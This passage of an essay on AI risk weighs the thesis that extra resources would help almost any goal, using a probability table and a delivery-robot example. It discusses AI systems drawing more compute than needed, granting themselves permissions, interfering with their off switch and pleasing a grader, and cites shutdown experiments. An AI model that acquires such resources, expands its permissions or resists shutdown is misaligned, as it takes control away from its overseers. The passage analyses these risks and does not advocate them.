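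The thesis also gives her some idea of what to look for. Someone who knows nothing about a machine's goals can still check whether it draws more computing power than its job requires, grants itself permissions or interferes with its off switch. The experiments on shutdown and extra credits were designed to test such suspicions, and they were informative even when the models behaved well. A nearly certain claim can still suggest good tests, as Fisher's arithmetic did for people who study wasps.

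### Whether the other premises do all the work

Against this, a critic can point out that the thesis explains none of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Two readers might assign these probabilities to the four premises:

| Premise | Worried reader | Relaxed reader |
|---|---|---|
| More resources would help with most possible goals | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The goals of the machines people build are typical in this respect | 0.8 | 0.3 |
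| Getting the resources is worth the cost, and the machines act accordingly, to a dangerous degree | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| People fail to stop them | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All four, if independent | 0.27 | 0.003 |

The readers' results differ by a factor of more than ninety even though they agree completely about the first row, so more arguments for the weak thesis would not bring them closer together. They would do better to study training, or people's ability to intervene. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay against the view that AI will kill everyone, argues against this part of the case. Its main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't show with evidence that training will give AIs preferences very different from ours. That objection is about what AIs will want, whereas the weak thesis is about what would be useful to them.

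The critic can go further and remove the first premise. Suppose a company learns that its delivery robot wants to drop off as many parcels as possible, and that more batteries would let it drop off more. The company can then replace the first two rows of the table with the single premise that batteries would help *this* robot. It no longer matters whether batteries would help most possible robots, because that general claim was only a substitute for the particular knowledge the company now has.

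Nor does danger always depend on usefulness, since a habit of grabbing permissions could hitchhike on some other trait that earns reward.

The critic is right that the weak thesis adds nothing to a risk estimate for a system whose goals and surroundings we understand well. But developers don't yet know that much about their most capable models, and they have to decide what to check before they do. A company that can't tell whether its robot's goal is to deliver parcels, please its grader or do something else can still ask how much extra batteries would help with each goal. If they would help a good deal with nearly every goal the company considers, learning that the robot's goal is harmless won't be enough to justify leaving the battery store unlocked.
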